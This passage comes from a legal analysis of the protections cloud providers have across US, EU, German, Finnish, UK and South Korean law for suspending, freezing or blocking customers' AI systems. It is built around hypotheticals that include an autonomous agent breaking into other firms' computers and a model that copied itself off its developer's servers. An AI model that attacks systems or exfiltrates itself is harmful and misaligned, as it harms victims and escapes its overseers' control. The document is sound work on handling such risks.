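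The safest course is for providers to share the evidence but decide separately. Each should check its own logs, apply its own rules and record its reasons, and none should make its suspension depend on what the others do. This works reasonably well in Case A, where every provider can see the attack for itself, but less well in Case B, where a copied model that has attacked nothing leaves little evidence for a second provider to check. A delay of a few hours may also give the model enough time to move again.

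### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025, and has since passed only short-term renewals. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The February renewal lasted until September 30, 2026, and a stopgap funding law then extended the act to December 11, 2026.

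Most of Congress seems to support the law. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul told Roll Call that any long-term renewal must include an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the act through fiscal year 2035, and blames Paul for the lack of progress. Peters has also accused Paul of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials and whose past work on online misinformation Paul objects to.

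Congress is most likely to pass a long renewal through the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The two chambers had not resolved the difference by November 23. A plain extension would not change the legal position on suspensions, because the immunity would still leave out defensive measures unless Congress also rewrote it.

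A provider that inspected a workload during one of the lapses has a good argument that it is still protected. Wiley describes the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025, and Congress's drafting of these extensions supports that view. The text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) for the latest extension replaces the old end date in section 1510(a) with a new one. If earlier extensions worked the same way, the statute now covers a single unbroken period that began in December 2015. However, one of Peters's bills would have made the liability protections retroactive for the lapse, which suggests that its drafters did not think a new date was enough.

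If the act expires again on December 11, a saving clause in section 1510(b) will keep it in force for any authorized action taken before the expiry and for information obtained through such an action. A provider that captured an agent's traffic on December 10 would therefore keep its immunity even if the customer sued in 2027. A capture on December 12 would have no protection under this act unless Congress restored that protection retroactively.

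Two situations would be less clear. First, the provider might capture the traffic on December 10 and warn another company on December 12. The saving clause covers "information obtained" before the expiry, so the later warning is arguably protected. During the first lapse, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised more cautiously that liability protection would not apply to exchanges after the expiry date. Second, a provider might freeze a machine on December 10 and keep it frozen into the new year. The decision to freeze came before the expiry, but the customer could argue that each further day of refusing to restore the machine was a new act that the law no longer authorized.

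## US protections tied to a government order or a narrow purpose

Section 230 and CISA 2015 mostly concern suspensions that a provider chooses to make. A provider that suspends a system under a government order can hardly claim to have acted "voluntarily" under Section 230(c)(2)(A), but its legal position is usually stronger overall, even without a special immunity. Contract law generally excuses a firm that cannot perform without disobeying an official order, and many cloud contracts include their own exception for such orders.

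Who could give such an order is less clear, since Perez found no AI-specific legal instrument that covers the servers. An executive order cannot by itself take away a customer's right to sue, so the protection has to come from the statute that authorizes the order. The two most likely statutes are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry toward national defense.

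### Emergency orders and sanctions

To use IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the President to regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The President may also block such property during an investigation, so the government could order a freeze before proving anything.

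These powers would cover an attacking agent that a foreign company runs on American servers, which is one version of Case A, but not most versions of Case C, where an American company owns the suspected model. In Case B, the false account details may hide whether any foreigner is involved.

A provider that obeys an order under the act gets two protections. First, compliance is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the provider's obligation, which should include a contractual promise to keep the customer's machines running. Second, nobody is liable in any court for what they do in good faith "pursuant to and in reliance on" the act, or any "regulation, instruction, or direction" under it. The second protection is not limited to particular claims, so it should also defeat a negligence claim from a clinic whose booking system went down.

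The Ninth Circuit decided in April 2026 that a provider can be protected even if the government left it some choice. According to FindLaw's *Nia v. Bank of America*, sanctions rules forbid American banks to serve people who ordinarily live in Iran, so Bank of America asked customers with Iranian citizenship to prove periodically that they lived elsewhere. Mohammad Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, twice sent in an immigration form that the bank's letters had wrongly listed as permanent proof of residence. The bank rejected the second copy. Nia thought the bank's next request for documents was a mistake and ignored it, and the bank closed his account. He sued for discrimination.

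The judges applied the immunity even though no rule required the bank to screen customers by citizenship. They reasoned that Treasury Department guidance encouraged banks to run risk-based compliance programs and that the statute leaves banks some discretion about how to comply. They held that the mix-up over the form did not show bad faith, and neither did a handful of complaints against a bank that had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016. However, the bank won only after both sides had gathered evidence, so a provider cannot count on early dismissal based on this case. The trial court had also let Nia's claim about inadequate notice continue, though Nia later dropped it.

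Cloud providers have to obey sanctions too. If a provider suspends the account in Case B because its checks suggest that the holder is in Iran, *Nia* would probably protect it even if the checks were wrong. But the protection depends on the provider's actual reason. If its records show that it feared the model and ran the sanctions check afterwards to justify the freeze, the customer can dispute its good faith. The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024, which relied partly on IEEPA, would have made providers verify foreign customers' identities. If a rule of that kind became final, a provider that closed an account over false details would be in much the same position as the bank.

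IEEPA can protect a provider that has not received a formal command, but the instruction or guidance the provider follows must be issued under that act. An FBI official who calls about an attacking AI agent is not using IEEPA, so the act does not protect a provider that does what the official asks.

Customers can also challenge the order itself, because IEEPA does not let the President restrict imports or exports of "informational materials" in any format. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked orders that would have stopped American companies from hosting TikTok. An AI developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers, and perhaps about a model's weights. The exception does not cover some exports that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism, which could matter in Case C. A provider that obeyed before a judge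 blocked the order could still claim good-faith reliance, although the statute does not address invalid orders.

### Defense production orders

Under the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4557), nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for conduct that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with a rule, regulation or order under the statute, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The section does not mention good faith.

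Section 707 of the Defense Production Act provides a defense only against damages, so it would not block a court order to restore service. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case brought by manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that the section does not require the government to reimburse a company for the costs of defending and settling lawsuits.

The act probably does not let the government order a suspension. Its central power is to make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work. If the military needed a provider's servers for an urgent job and an AI developer lost its place, the provider would not owe the developer damages. An order to stop a model because it is dangerous has a different purpose. The President may also allocate services and facilities for national defense. Government lawyers could argue that withholding computing power from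 a dangerous model is a form of allocation, but this argument is untested. In October 2023, President Biden used the act to order companies to report on large AI training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company could have claimed the act's protection for its reporting, but not for suspending a customer.

The statute protects compliance with a "rule, regulation, or order", which seems to exclude a mere request. The Commerce Department's regulations are slightly broader and protect compliance with "an official action". A federal appeals court went further in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), where an airline sued over jets that arrived late, partly because officials had informally pressed the manufacturer to put Vietnam War orders first. The court held that the protection could cover compliance with informal demands of this kind.

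Those officials had the power to impose the same priorities formally. An official who asks a cloud company to shut off a worrying customer may have no power to order it. The provider should ask which law the request relies on and get the answer in writing.

Most of the act's powers will expire on December 11, 2026, under the stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026). A pending House bill would extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that Section 4557 does not expire with them. A provider that obeyed an order in November would therefore still have its defense in January, even if the government could no longer issue orders.

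### Helping to defend federal networks

The Cybersecurity Act of 2015, the larger law that contains CISA 2015, gives separate immunity to companies that help protect the government's networks. Under the U.S. Code section *Federal intrusion detection and prevention system*, the Department of Homeland Security inspects traffic to and from federal agencies and can block dangerous traffic. It may contract with private companies for this work or "otherwise request and obtain" their assistance. Nobody can sue a company over assistance that follows the statute and any contract or agreement under it.

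If the agent in Case A attacked a federal agency, a provider in this program could block the agent's messages to that agency and be immune. A request from the department is probably enough, because the statute refers to requests alongside contracts. But the immunity clause refers only to a "contract or agreement", so a cautious provider would sign a short agreement first. The program does not cover freezing the customer's machines or stopping an attack on a private hospital. A participating company may use the agency traffic it sees only to protect agencies or to carry out its contracts with the department, so it could not freely use that traffic as evidence for a wider suspension.

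The statute also provides that the immunity does not authorize an internet service provider to "break a user agreement with a customer" unless the customer consents. This most naturally means that the customer can still sue for breach of contract, since the sentence would otherwise have no effect. A cloud company could argue that it is not an "Internet service provider", which the section does not define, but that would be a weak basis for ignoring a contract. The provider would do better to argue that its terms already allow it to block attacks.

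This program's authority also ends on December 11 unless Congress renews it. The U.S. Code's *Termination* section preserves the immunity for help a company gave while the program was authorized.

### Copyright and stolen models

Copyright law offers a protection that does not involve the government. Section 512(g)(1) of title 17 protects a service provider from "any claim" over removing or disabling access to material in good faith, if someone says the material infringes copyright or infringement is apparent from the circumstances. This holds even if the material turns out not to infringe. "Any claim" is wide enough to include breach of contract and conversion, and "removal" plausibly includes deletion.

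In Case B, the model may well have been copied without its developer's permission. The developer can send the provider a formal notice identifying the model and stating that the copy is unauthorized. Meta sent GitHub such a notice in March 2023 about a program that downloaded leaked weights of its LLaMA model.

To keep its immunity after acting on a notice, the provider must promptly tell the customer. If the customer sends a counter-notice, the provider must forward it to the developer and restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the developer first reports that it has sued. A provider that deletes the model should therefore keep a copy it can restore.

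The put-back rule poses only a limited problem when the material may be a dangerous AI system. A counter-notice requires a name, an address, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. A thief is unlikely to provide these truthfully, and a developer that has lost a valuable model has a strong reason to sue in time to prevent its restoration. The provider can also refuse to restore the model. It would then lose only this immunity, and the account holder's contract claim is weak anyway. The put-back steps do not apply if the provider identifies the stolen model on its own and acts without a notice, for example because the file's digital fingerprint matches a known leak.

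A customer could argue that model weights have no copyright, because American law requires a human author and an automated process produces the weights. Courts have not settled this. A model that copied itself off the developer's computers raises another difficulty, because no person made the copy. Neither objection should defeat the provider's immunity if it acted in good faith, because section 512(g)(1) does not depend on whether the copy infringes. The code that comes with the weights is also more clearly subject to copyright.

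The immunity covers the infringing material and activity, but not necessarily everything else on the account. It does not cover inspecting the account or warning other firms. The provider must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. The concern in Cases A and C has nothing to do with copying, so a provider that used a copyright complaint as an excuse would put its good faith in doubt.

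### Capturing traffic and disclosing files

Federal wiretap law allows employees of companies that carry communications to intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's "rights or property" (18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i)). In *United States v. McLaren* (1997), a cell phone fraud case, a federal court required a "substantial nexus" between the monitoring and the threat to the company.

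A provider in Case A can use this exception to capture the agent's traffic if the attack also threatens its own network or business. The exception probably does not cover a provider that acts only to protect the victims, or one in Case C that acts because of what a model might tell someone. It authorizes the capture under the wiretap statute but does not affect contract claims. CISA 2015's monitoring immunity is broader, but if that law lapses, the wiretap exception, which has no expiry date, becomes the provider's main protection for capturing traffic.

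The Stored Communications Act lets a provider look at the files and messages stored on its servers but restricts whom it may share them with. Under section 2702, a provider may give another company records about a customer, such as login times and internet addresses, but generally not the contents of files or messages. It can therefore warn other cloud providers about the addresses an agent uses without violating the act, though its privacy promises still apply. One exception allows a provider to disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property.

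A separate emergency rule lets a provider give contents or records to a US government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. This rule fits Case C better than most of Case A. If a provider found a log of a model guiding a user through the production of a pathogen, it could very likely send the log to the FBI. A log of an agent stealing passwords would not qualify unless the theft endangered someone, for example because the agent was inside a hospital's systems. A suspicion that a model has a dangerous ability is a weak basis for claiming an emergency if there is no sign that anybody is about to use that ability.

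Section 2707(e) adds a complete defense for providers that rely in good faith on a court order or a "statutory authorization", among other things. The defense covers claims under the act "or any other law", which could include a claim that the provider broke its privacy promises. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless* (2017), a customer sued Verizon for giving his phone records to a detective who had reported an emergency, and a federal appeals court upheld the early dismissal of the suit.

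The same defense covers a request to preserve evidence under section 2703(f). Without a judge's approval, a government agency can require a provider to keep existing records and other evidence for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days. The defense protects a provider that keeps a copy of a suspended machine more firmly than CISA 2015 does. It does not protect the suspension, because the provider can copy the machine and leave it running.

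### Approved anti-terrorism technologies

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits over products and services that the Department of Homeland Security has approved for use against terrorism. A provider could seek approval for the system it uses to detect and isolate dangerous agents. Basic approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires and rules out punitive damages. Certification, the higher level, adds a presumption that the seller is not liable. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

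These limits apply only to claims that arise from an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides which events count. MGM Resorts invoked these limits after the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, where a certified company had provided security. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and the parties settled before a court ruled on MGM's argument.

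The SAFETY Act would not limit a claim by a customer whose harmless AI system the provider suspended by mistake, because the claim does not arise from an act of terrorism. The law is more useful when the provider's approved system fails to stop an AI agent that carries out a terrorist attack and the victims sue.

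## European law on voluntary and security-based restriction

European law has no close equivalent of Section 230(c)(2). The most similar provision, Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, helps protect a provider from claims by people harmed by what its customers store, but not from claims by the customers themselves. Customers suspended in the European Union also have rights that American customers mostly lack, including a right to written reasons.

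### What Article 7 protects

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a hosting provider from liability for illegal material that a customer stores if the provider does not know about it, or removes or blocks it quickly once it does. Since *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice has reserved this exemption for hosts that play a neutral, passive role. Providers therefore worried that inspecting their customers' machines would make them too active to qualify.

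Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a provider does not lose its liability exemption "solely because" it, in good faith and diligently, investigates on its own initiative or takes other measures to find and remove illegal content. The Court of Justice had already held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that YouTube did not become an active participant in copyright infringement merely by using software to detect it.

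If a customer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the provider, the provider can claim the hosting exemption. Under Article 7, the hospital cannot argue that the provider lost the exemption by running its own security checks. If the provider suspends a harmless agent and the customer sues, Article 7 doesn't help the provider, because a hosting exemption never covers a customer's claim over lost service.

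Article 7 gives providers only limited protection, even against claims by victims. If an investigation finds something illegal, the provider then knows about it and must act or lose the exemption. The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy criticized the draft article in *The Good Samaritan That Wasn't* (2021), whose title refers to the "Good Samaritan" heading of the American provision.

Unlike CISA 2015, the DSA's liability exemption gives a provider a reason to suspend. Under Article 16, hosts must let anyone report illegal content, and a report counts as knowledge if a careful provider could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A provider that ignores such a report about an attacking agent can no longer rely on the exemption if the victims sue. If it suspends the agent and the report was wrong, it has no equivalent protection against the customer's claims.

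### Whether a dangerous AI system is illegal content

Article 7 covers only searches for *illegal content*, which the DSA defines as information that breaks EU or national law, either "in itself or in relation to an activity". The definition is broad, and code and model weights are information, but it is difficult to identify a law that they break.

In Case A, the agent is breaking into other firms' computers, which is a crime in every EU country. A 2013 EU directive on cyberattacks also requires countries to criminalize supplying programs designed mainly for such crimes, if the supplier intends that use. The agent's code would very likely qualify as information related to an illegal activity. Crimes generally require a person with intent, which complicates this slightly when an agent acts on its own, but I would not expect a court to treat an ongoing intrusion as lawful for that reason.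 In the Modal incident, the customer's application was careless and probably not illegal, so "information related to an illegal activity" describes the agent better than the account.

The copied model in Case B is illegal content if its presence infringes copyright or trade secret rights. A false name on the account does not make the model illegal.

Case C is again the hardest. No general EU rule forbids owning a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The EU AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, but having a dangerous ability is not one of them. The Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The DSA's preamble treats the sale of non-compliant products as illegal content, and a provider could argue that the same applies to such a model if its developer offered it in the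 EU without meeting this requirement. The argument is untested, and a provider could rarely tell from outside whether a developer had done its risk assessment.

In practice, a provider in Case C would rely on its terms of service. The DSA allows this, but the wording of Article 7 does not cover searches for dangerous material that is legal. The *YouTube* decision gives the provider better support for such searches.

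### What the suspended customer can demand

The DSA gives customers several procedural rights. Only some of them bind a firm that rents out servers.

| DSA article | What the customer can demand | Does it bind a cloud or web host? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear published terms on restrictions, applied with care and in proportion | Yes |
| 17 | A specific statement of reasons | Yes |
| 20 | A free internal complaint, for six months after the decision | Only if the service is an online platform |
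| 21 | Review by a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding | Only if the service is an online platform |

An *online platform* is a host that also distributes its customers' information to the public, as a social network does. The DSA's preamble classes cloud computing as hosting and says that cloud and web hosting firms do not become platforms merely by supplying the infrastructure for somebody else's website or app. A company that rents out virtual machines is therefore normally subject only to Articles 14 and 17. A public repository of AI models, such as Hugging Face's, looks much more like a platform and would probably be subject to all four articles, unless it qualified for the DSA's exemption for small firms.

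Article 17 applies when a host suspends a service or account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms. The host must tell the customer the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or contract term the customer broke, and how to challenge the decision. It must send this statement by the time the suspension takes effect, so it does not have to warn the customer first. The duty does not apply if the host has no working contact details for the customer, which may be true in Case B.

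The agent's code and commands in Case A are information, so Article 17 arguably applies even though the provider objected to the agent's behavior. The provider could argue otherwise, but sending a short statement costs much less than litigating the point. Case C is harder because a precise explanation might reveal how the provider detects dangerous models, or which questions draw out the dangerous answers. Article 17 requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which leaves room to withhold such details.

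These duties add to the provider's legal risk. Under Article 54, customers can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, and national regulators can impose fines. Article 14 also requires proportionate enforcement. A customer whose entire account was suspended because of one virtual machine could argue that the suspension was disproportionate, an argument Section 230 does not give it.

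A host may also have a duty to report before the suspension is complete. Under Article 18, a host that comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or courts. In Case C, a log of a user working through the production of a pathogen would probably trigger this duty, while a general suspicion about the model's abilities would not. American law permits a similar disclosure but does not require it.

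National courts can be stricter about contracts than the DSA. In July 2021, before the DSA existed, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Facebook in two cases about posts the company had deleted as hate speech. The court found Facebook's terms invalid because they did not promise to tell users about a deletion afterwards, or to warn them before blocking an account and consider their response. It ordered Facebook to restore the posts. It accepted that a company could skip the advance hearing in narrow exceptional cases, provided its terms described them.

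The judges were weighing users' freedom of expression, which matters less for a payroll server, and German courts review standard terms between businesses more leniently than consumer terms. Still, a provider with German customers should write the emergency exception into its terms rather than assume a court will imply one.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to move their data and software to another provider, usually within 30 days of the end of a notice period. A suspended developer could invoke this right to get its model out. The provider could refuse to hand over a stolen model, since the account holder has no right to it. Refusing would be much harder in Case C, where the customer owns the model and nobody has shown that it is illegal.

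### Security exceptions for internet access companies

The Open Internet Regulation of 2015 forbids companies that sell internet access from blocking or slowing particular traffic. The European Commission lists three exceptions, for legal obligations, the integrity of the network and temporary congestion. In the text reproduced by the legal database vLex, the second exception, Article 3(3)(b), covers measures needed to preserve the "integrity and security" of the network, of services provided over it and of users' equipment. Operators may use this exception only for as long as necessary.

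National telecom regulators enforce these limits, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has written a guideline on how to assess a security measure (ENISA, 2018). The European telecom regulators' joint guidelines give examples that would fit Case A well, such as blocking internet addresses that an attack is coming from.

But the regulation generally does not cover cloud companies. It defines internet access as a publicly available service that connects people to virtually all of the internet. A cloud customer's machines reach the internet through the provider's network, but the customer is buying computing. Since the ban on blocking does not apply to the provider, the provider does not need the exception. A telecom company that also rents out servers would have to follow the regulation only in its internet access business.

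Even for a company that the regulation covers, Article 3(3)(b) only lifts a prohibition. An operator that blocks an attacking agent in accordance with it has not broken the regulation, but the customer can still sue for breach of contract, and the operator will have to rely on the contract or national law for its defense. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would make the open internet rules part of a broader telecom law.

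### Germany's Telecommunications Act

Section 169 of Germany's Telecommunications Act goes further by expressly permitting an operator to act against its own customer. Under subsection 6, the operator may restrict, redirect or stop a customer's use of the service until a disturbance ends. It may do so only if the measure is necessary to protect the systems of the operator, that customer or other users, and the customer has not fixed the problem promptly or is unlikely to do so. Subsection 7 also lets the operator restrict traffic to sources of disturbance.

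This would suit the Modal incident very well, since lawmakers evidently had in mind the owner of an infected computer whose only fault was neglecting it. However, section 169 applies to telecommunications services, which don't include ordinary server rental. It also covers disturbances, not worrying abilities, so it would not apply to Case C even if it covered cloud companies.

Telecom companies find the section too narrow. Bitkom's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a statement from the German digital industry association, calls for a clear legal basis for redirecting and blocking malicious traffic. Bitkom wants subsection 7 to also cover malicious content where blocking is needed to protect users from financial loss. It also complains that operators may process traffic data only to detect faults, and that courts and the data protection authority limit storage to seven days.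 The seven-day limit would seriously constrain an operator watching for an AI agent that prepares its attack over several weeks.

Section 169 does not mention liability, but such a permission protects operators more in Germany than CISA 2015's authorization does in the United States. German law generally awards damages for breach of contract only if the defendant breached a duty, and for harm to property only if the act was unlawful. An operator that did what a statute allows can usually deny both. However, section 169 covers only actual disturbances, not suspected ones.

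Contract damages in Germany also depend on fault, which the law presumes. A provider that made a mistake, including a cloud company outside section 169, can avoid damages by proving that it took proper care. The customer could still demand its service back, as with the defenses limited to damages described earlier.

### Germany's new cybersecurity law

As introduced in June, the German government's cybersecurity bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), would not give cloud companies the power that telecom operators have to restrict or stop a user's service. It would require digital services to tell a user promptly about a disturbance that comes from the user's use of the service, and would let them redirect traffic as far as necessary to deliver that message. A cloud company would still need to rely on its contract to restrict or stop the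 service.

The bill is more important for government-ordered suspensions. It would let the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police prohibit operating a computer system that poses a danger, and order digital services to redirect or block dangerous traffic. Disobeying could bring a fine of up to €500,000. The national cybersecurity agency could also order certain providers to redirect or block traffic.

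The danger has to involve listed computer crimes, such as data theft and sabotage. Case A would usually meet that requirement. Case B might, because the list includes handling stolen data, which Bitkom criticizes as reaching too far ahead of any attack. Case C would not. The Federal Criminal Police would also need a reason to be involved, such as an attack on a federal agency or a serious danger that Germany can stop only together with other countries. An agent attacking one private company from a server in Frankfurt might not give them that reason.

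A customer might sue a provider that obeyed such an order. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked the government how it would prevent claims against companies by third parties who suffer losses. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains both the question and the government's reply. The government rejected the Bundesrat's proposals as a whole and said that companies acting on a security agency's order are in principle not liable.

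That is probably right under German law, since a provider can hardly breach a duty by doing what a valid order requires. But Bitkom had asked for an express rule that operators of critical facilities are not liable for damage from measures the state orders or carries out, and the bill as introduced contained none. The government's explanation does not bind a court, and "in principle" leaves room for exceptions. An exception could easily cover a provider that froze a whole server when the order covered only one customer's traffic. Bitkom also stresses that orders must not endanger the service promised to uninvolved customers, which is a real risk where many customers share equipment.

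The police could also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the order, and this ban could last more than a year if a court agreed. The customer would then see an unexplained outage and might well sue the provider, which would not be allowed to give its best defense.

*Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), on the government-backed site deutschland.de, reported the Bundestag's approval of the new powers in November. The Bundesrat then approved the law, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

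### Finland's broader permission

Finland's Act on Electronic Communications Services comes closer to covering a cloud company. Section 272 lets a "communications provider" take necessary measures to protect information security, including automatically analyzing messages, blocking them and removing malicious software from them. The act defines this term to include telecom operators, organizations that run their own networks, and others that carry electronic communications for more than private purposes. A cloud company that carries traffic between its customers' machines and the internet plausibly belongs to the last group.

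If so, section 272 would support capturing an agent's traffic and cutting its network connection in Case A. It fits a freeze less well, because pausing a machine is not a way of handling messages. The measures must be proportionate to the threat, must not restrict speech or privacy more than necessary, and must end when they are no longer needed. As in Germany, the section permits the measures but does not mention lawsuits. It helps most against a claim that the provider violated the confidentiality of communications. CISA 2015's monitoring immunity fills roughly the same gap in the United States.

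### What NIS2 and the AI Act leave out

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to make larger cloud and data center companies manage risks to their systems, handle incidents, and limit the effects on their customers and on other services. A provider can argue that suspending an attacking agent is part of handling an incident, and that it should not be liable to a customer for meeting a legal duty. A court would probably give this argument some weight in Case A. But the directive's list of minimum measures, which includes incident handling, backup management and multi-factor authentication, does not mention suspending a customer. The measures must also be "appropriate and proportionate", so the customer can reply that a narrower step would have been enough.

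The one small protection in NIS2 is that a company does not face increased liability merely for reporting an incident to the authorities. This covers the warning to the government but not the suspension, which remains at the provider's own risk.

In 2026, the Commission proposed changes to NIS2 and a replacement for the EU's Cybersecurity Act. According to *Update zur Cybersicherheit* (2026), a client note from the German law firm SZA, the NIS2 changes mainly aim to clarify and simplify the rules. The new act would deal with supply chain security and certification. Neither aim has much to do with a customer's claim for wrongful suspension.

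The AI Act adds even less. Its duties fall on companies that develop AI systems, use them professionally, or import and distribute them. (The act calls developers "providers".) A cloud company that only rents out servers is none of these. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and national authorities have similar powers over other AI systems. But these orders go to the developer or another regulated company. A cloud company that suspended the model because of such an order would be acting voluntarily, though with strong evidence for its decision.

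The AI Act expressly leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and reduce paperwork, and would not add any protection for hosts.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the DSA became law. It kept the older European hosting exemption, which has the same limits, but it has no equivalent of Article 7, and British cloud customers have no right to reasons under Article 17. But under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that deals on its own standard terms can rely on a clause allowing it to withhold the service only if the clause is reasonable. The act does not apply to some international contracts, and many cloud customers contract with a foreign company.

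The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government order a suspension. The government introduced it in the House of Commons in November 2025, and the Commons debated its principles in January 2026 before sending it to committee. As introduced, the bill extends existing cybersecurity rules, which already cover cloud companies, to data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner.

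A minister could give directions to a regulated company if a compromised or threatened computer system created a risk to national security. The power seems broad enough to include an order to isolate a customer's machines. Ignoring a direction could cost up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A serious version of Case A could meet the test, and so could Case B if the stolen model was a powerful hacking tool. Case C probably could not, because the threat is to people rather than to a computer system.

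The bill as introduced does not appear to include an express immunity for companies that obey. They would rely on ordinary English law, which generally excuses a company from a contractual promise that has become illegal to keep. If the customer sued for negligence or interference, the company could argue that Parliament authorized the harm, but this defense covers only harm that the direction made unavoidable. If the minister ordered a company to block one agent's traffic and it also deleted the customer's model, it would have to justify the deletion separately.

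## Asia-Pacific statutes and trade agreements

Some Asia-Pacific statutes come closer than European law to protecting a provider that suspends a system. South Korea has a rule written for data centers that cut off a customer, and laws in Japan and Australia bar some claims for damages over blocking. But none clearly bars a customer's claim when an ordinary cloud company suspends a running system on its own initiative. Two trade agreements contain broader protections, but firms mostly can't rely on them in court.

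### South Korea's rule for data centers

Article 46-2 of South Korea's Network Act lets a data center operator suspend all or part of its service. The Korean Law Information Center's *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection*, an English translation with amendments up to January 2024, gives three grounds:

- The operator expects an "abnormality" in one customer's system to cause serious trouble for other customers' networks or the data center's own.
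- It expects a security incident from outside to cause serious trouble for the data center.
- A serious security incident has occurred, and the science ministry or the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) asks the operator to suspend service.

The operator must immediately tell its customers the reasons, the time and the expected length of the suspension, and must resume service as soon as the cause ends. Because the rule concerns an abnormality in a system, the operator does not have to show that a running AI agent counts as content or "material", which is hard to do under Section 230.

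A cloud company may not be a "data center operator" under the act. The act defines the term as someone who runs clustered computing facilities to provide information services "for others", and distinguishes this from running a data center for one's own services. A company that rents out racks in its building clearly qualifies. A cloud company with its own building can argue that it runs the machines so that its customers can offer their services, but a suspended customer will answer that cloud computing is the company's own service. A cloud company that leases space in somebody else's data center has a weaker case because it looks like a customer there. The building's operator could cut off the cloud company, but the cloud company could not clearly use Article 46-2 against its own customers. A smaller host may also fall outside the definition, since Asia Business Daily reported that the act's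 protective duties apply to data centers with at least 500 square meters of computer room.

Article 46-2 contains no liability clause. It also allows a suspension only "as stipulated in the terms and conditions", so it probably does not help an operator whose contract has no matching clause. Under Article 44-2(6) of the same act, a service that takes down a defamatory post after a complaint may have its liability for the harm the post caused reduced or removed. The lack of a similar provision in Article 46-2 suggests that lawmakers meant to authorize the suspension and leave any damages to ordinary law.

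The authorization in Article 46-2 still gives the operator some legal protection. Korean law restricts unfair standard terms, but a customer would struggle to show that a clause is unfair if it repeats a statutory power. A clinic that lost its booking system would have to show that the operator acted unlawfully, which is hard if the operator complied with Article 46-2.

In Case A, where an agent is breaking into other firms' computers, whether the operator can act alone depends on where the victims are. It can if the agent is attacking other customers in the same data center or clogging the network they share. If the victims are elsewhere, and the operator's other customers are as safe as Modal's were, it cannot easily claim a danger to its own facility. It would then need a request from the ministry or KISA, which does not depend on any threat to the data center. The Korea Legislation Research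 Institute's older translation of the *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection* (2017) includes a duty to report intrusions immediately to one of these two bodies. The operator could use that report to ask for the request. An informal request from an American official would give a provider much less legal protection.

Another rule, Article 47-4(3), would apply more naturally to a case like the Modal incident, where the customer was careless. After a serious security incident, a "major provider" that foresees trouble for a customer's system or its own network may ask the customer to take protective steps set out in the contract. If the customer does nothing, the provider may temporarily restrict access. But major providers are registered telecom companies designated by government decree, so many cloud firms would not qualify.

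Case C, the model that might help someone make a pathogen, falls outside Article 46-2 because the model does not disturb a network. The closest Korean provision is Article 44-7, which bans circulating certain information online and lets the communications regulator order a service to stop carrying it. The banned categories include instructions for making guns or explosives, but not pathogens, so the regulator would have to rely on the category for information that aids a crime. It could issue an order only after the head of a relevant government agency had made a request and the service had refused a formal demand for correction. Even then, the ban covers information in circulation, not information that a model is suspected of being able to write.

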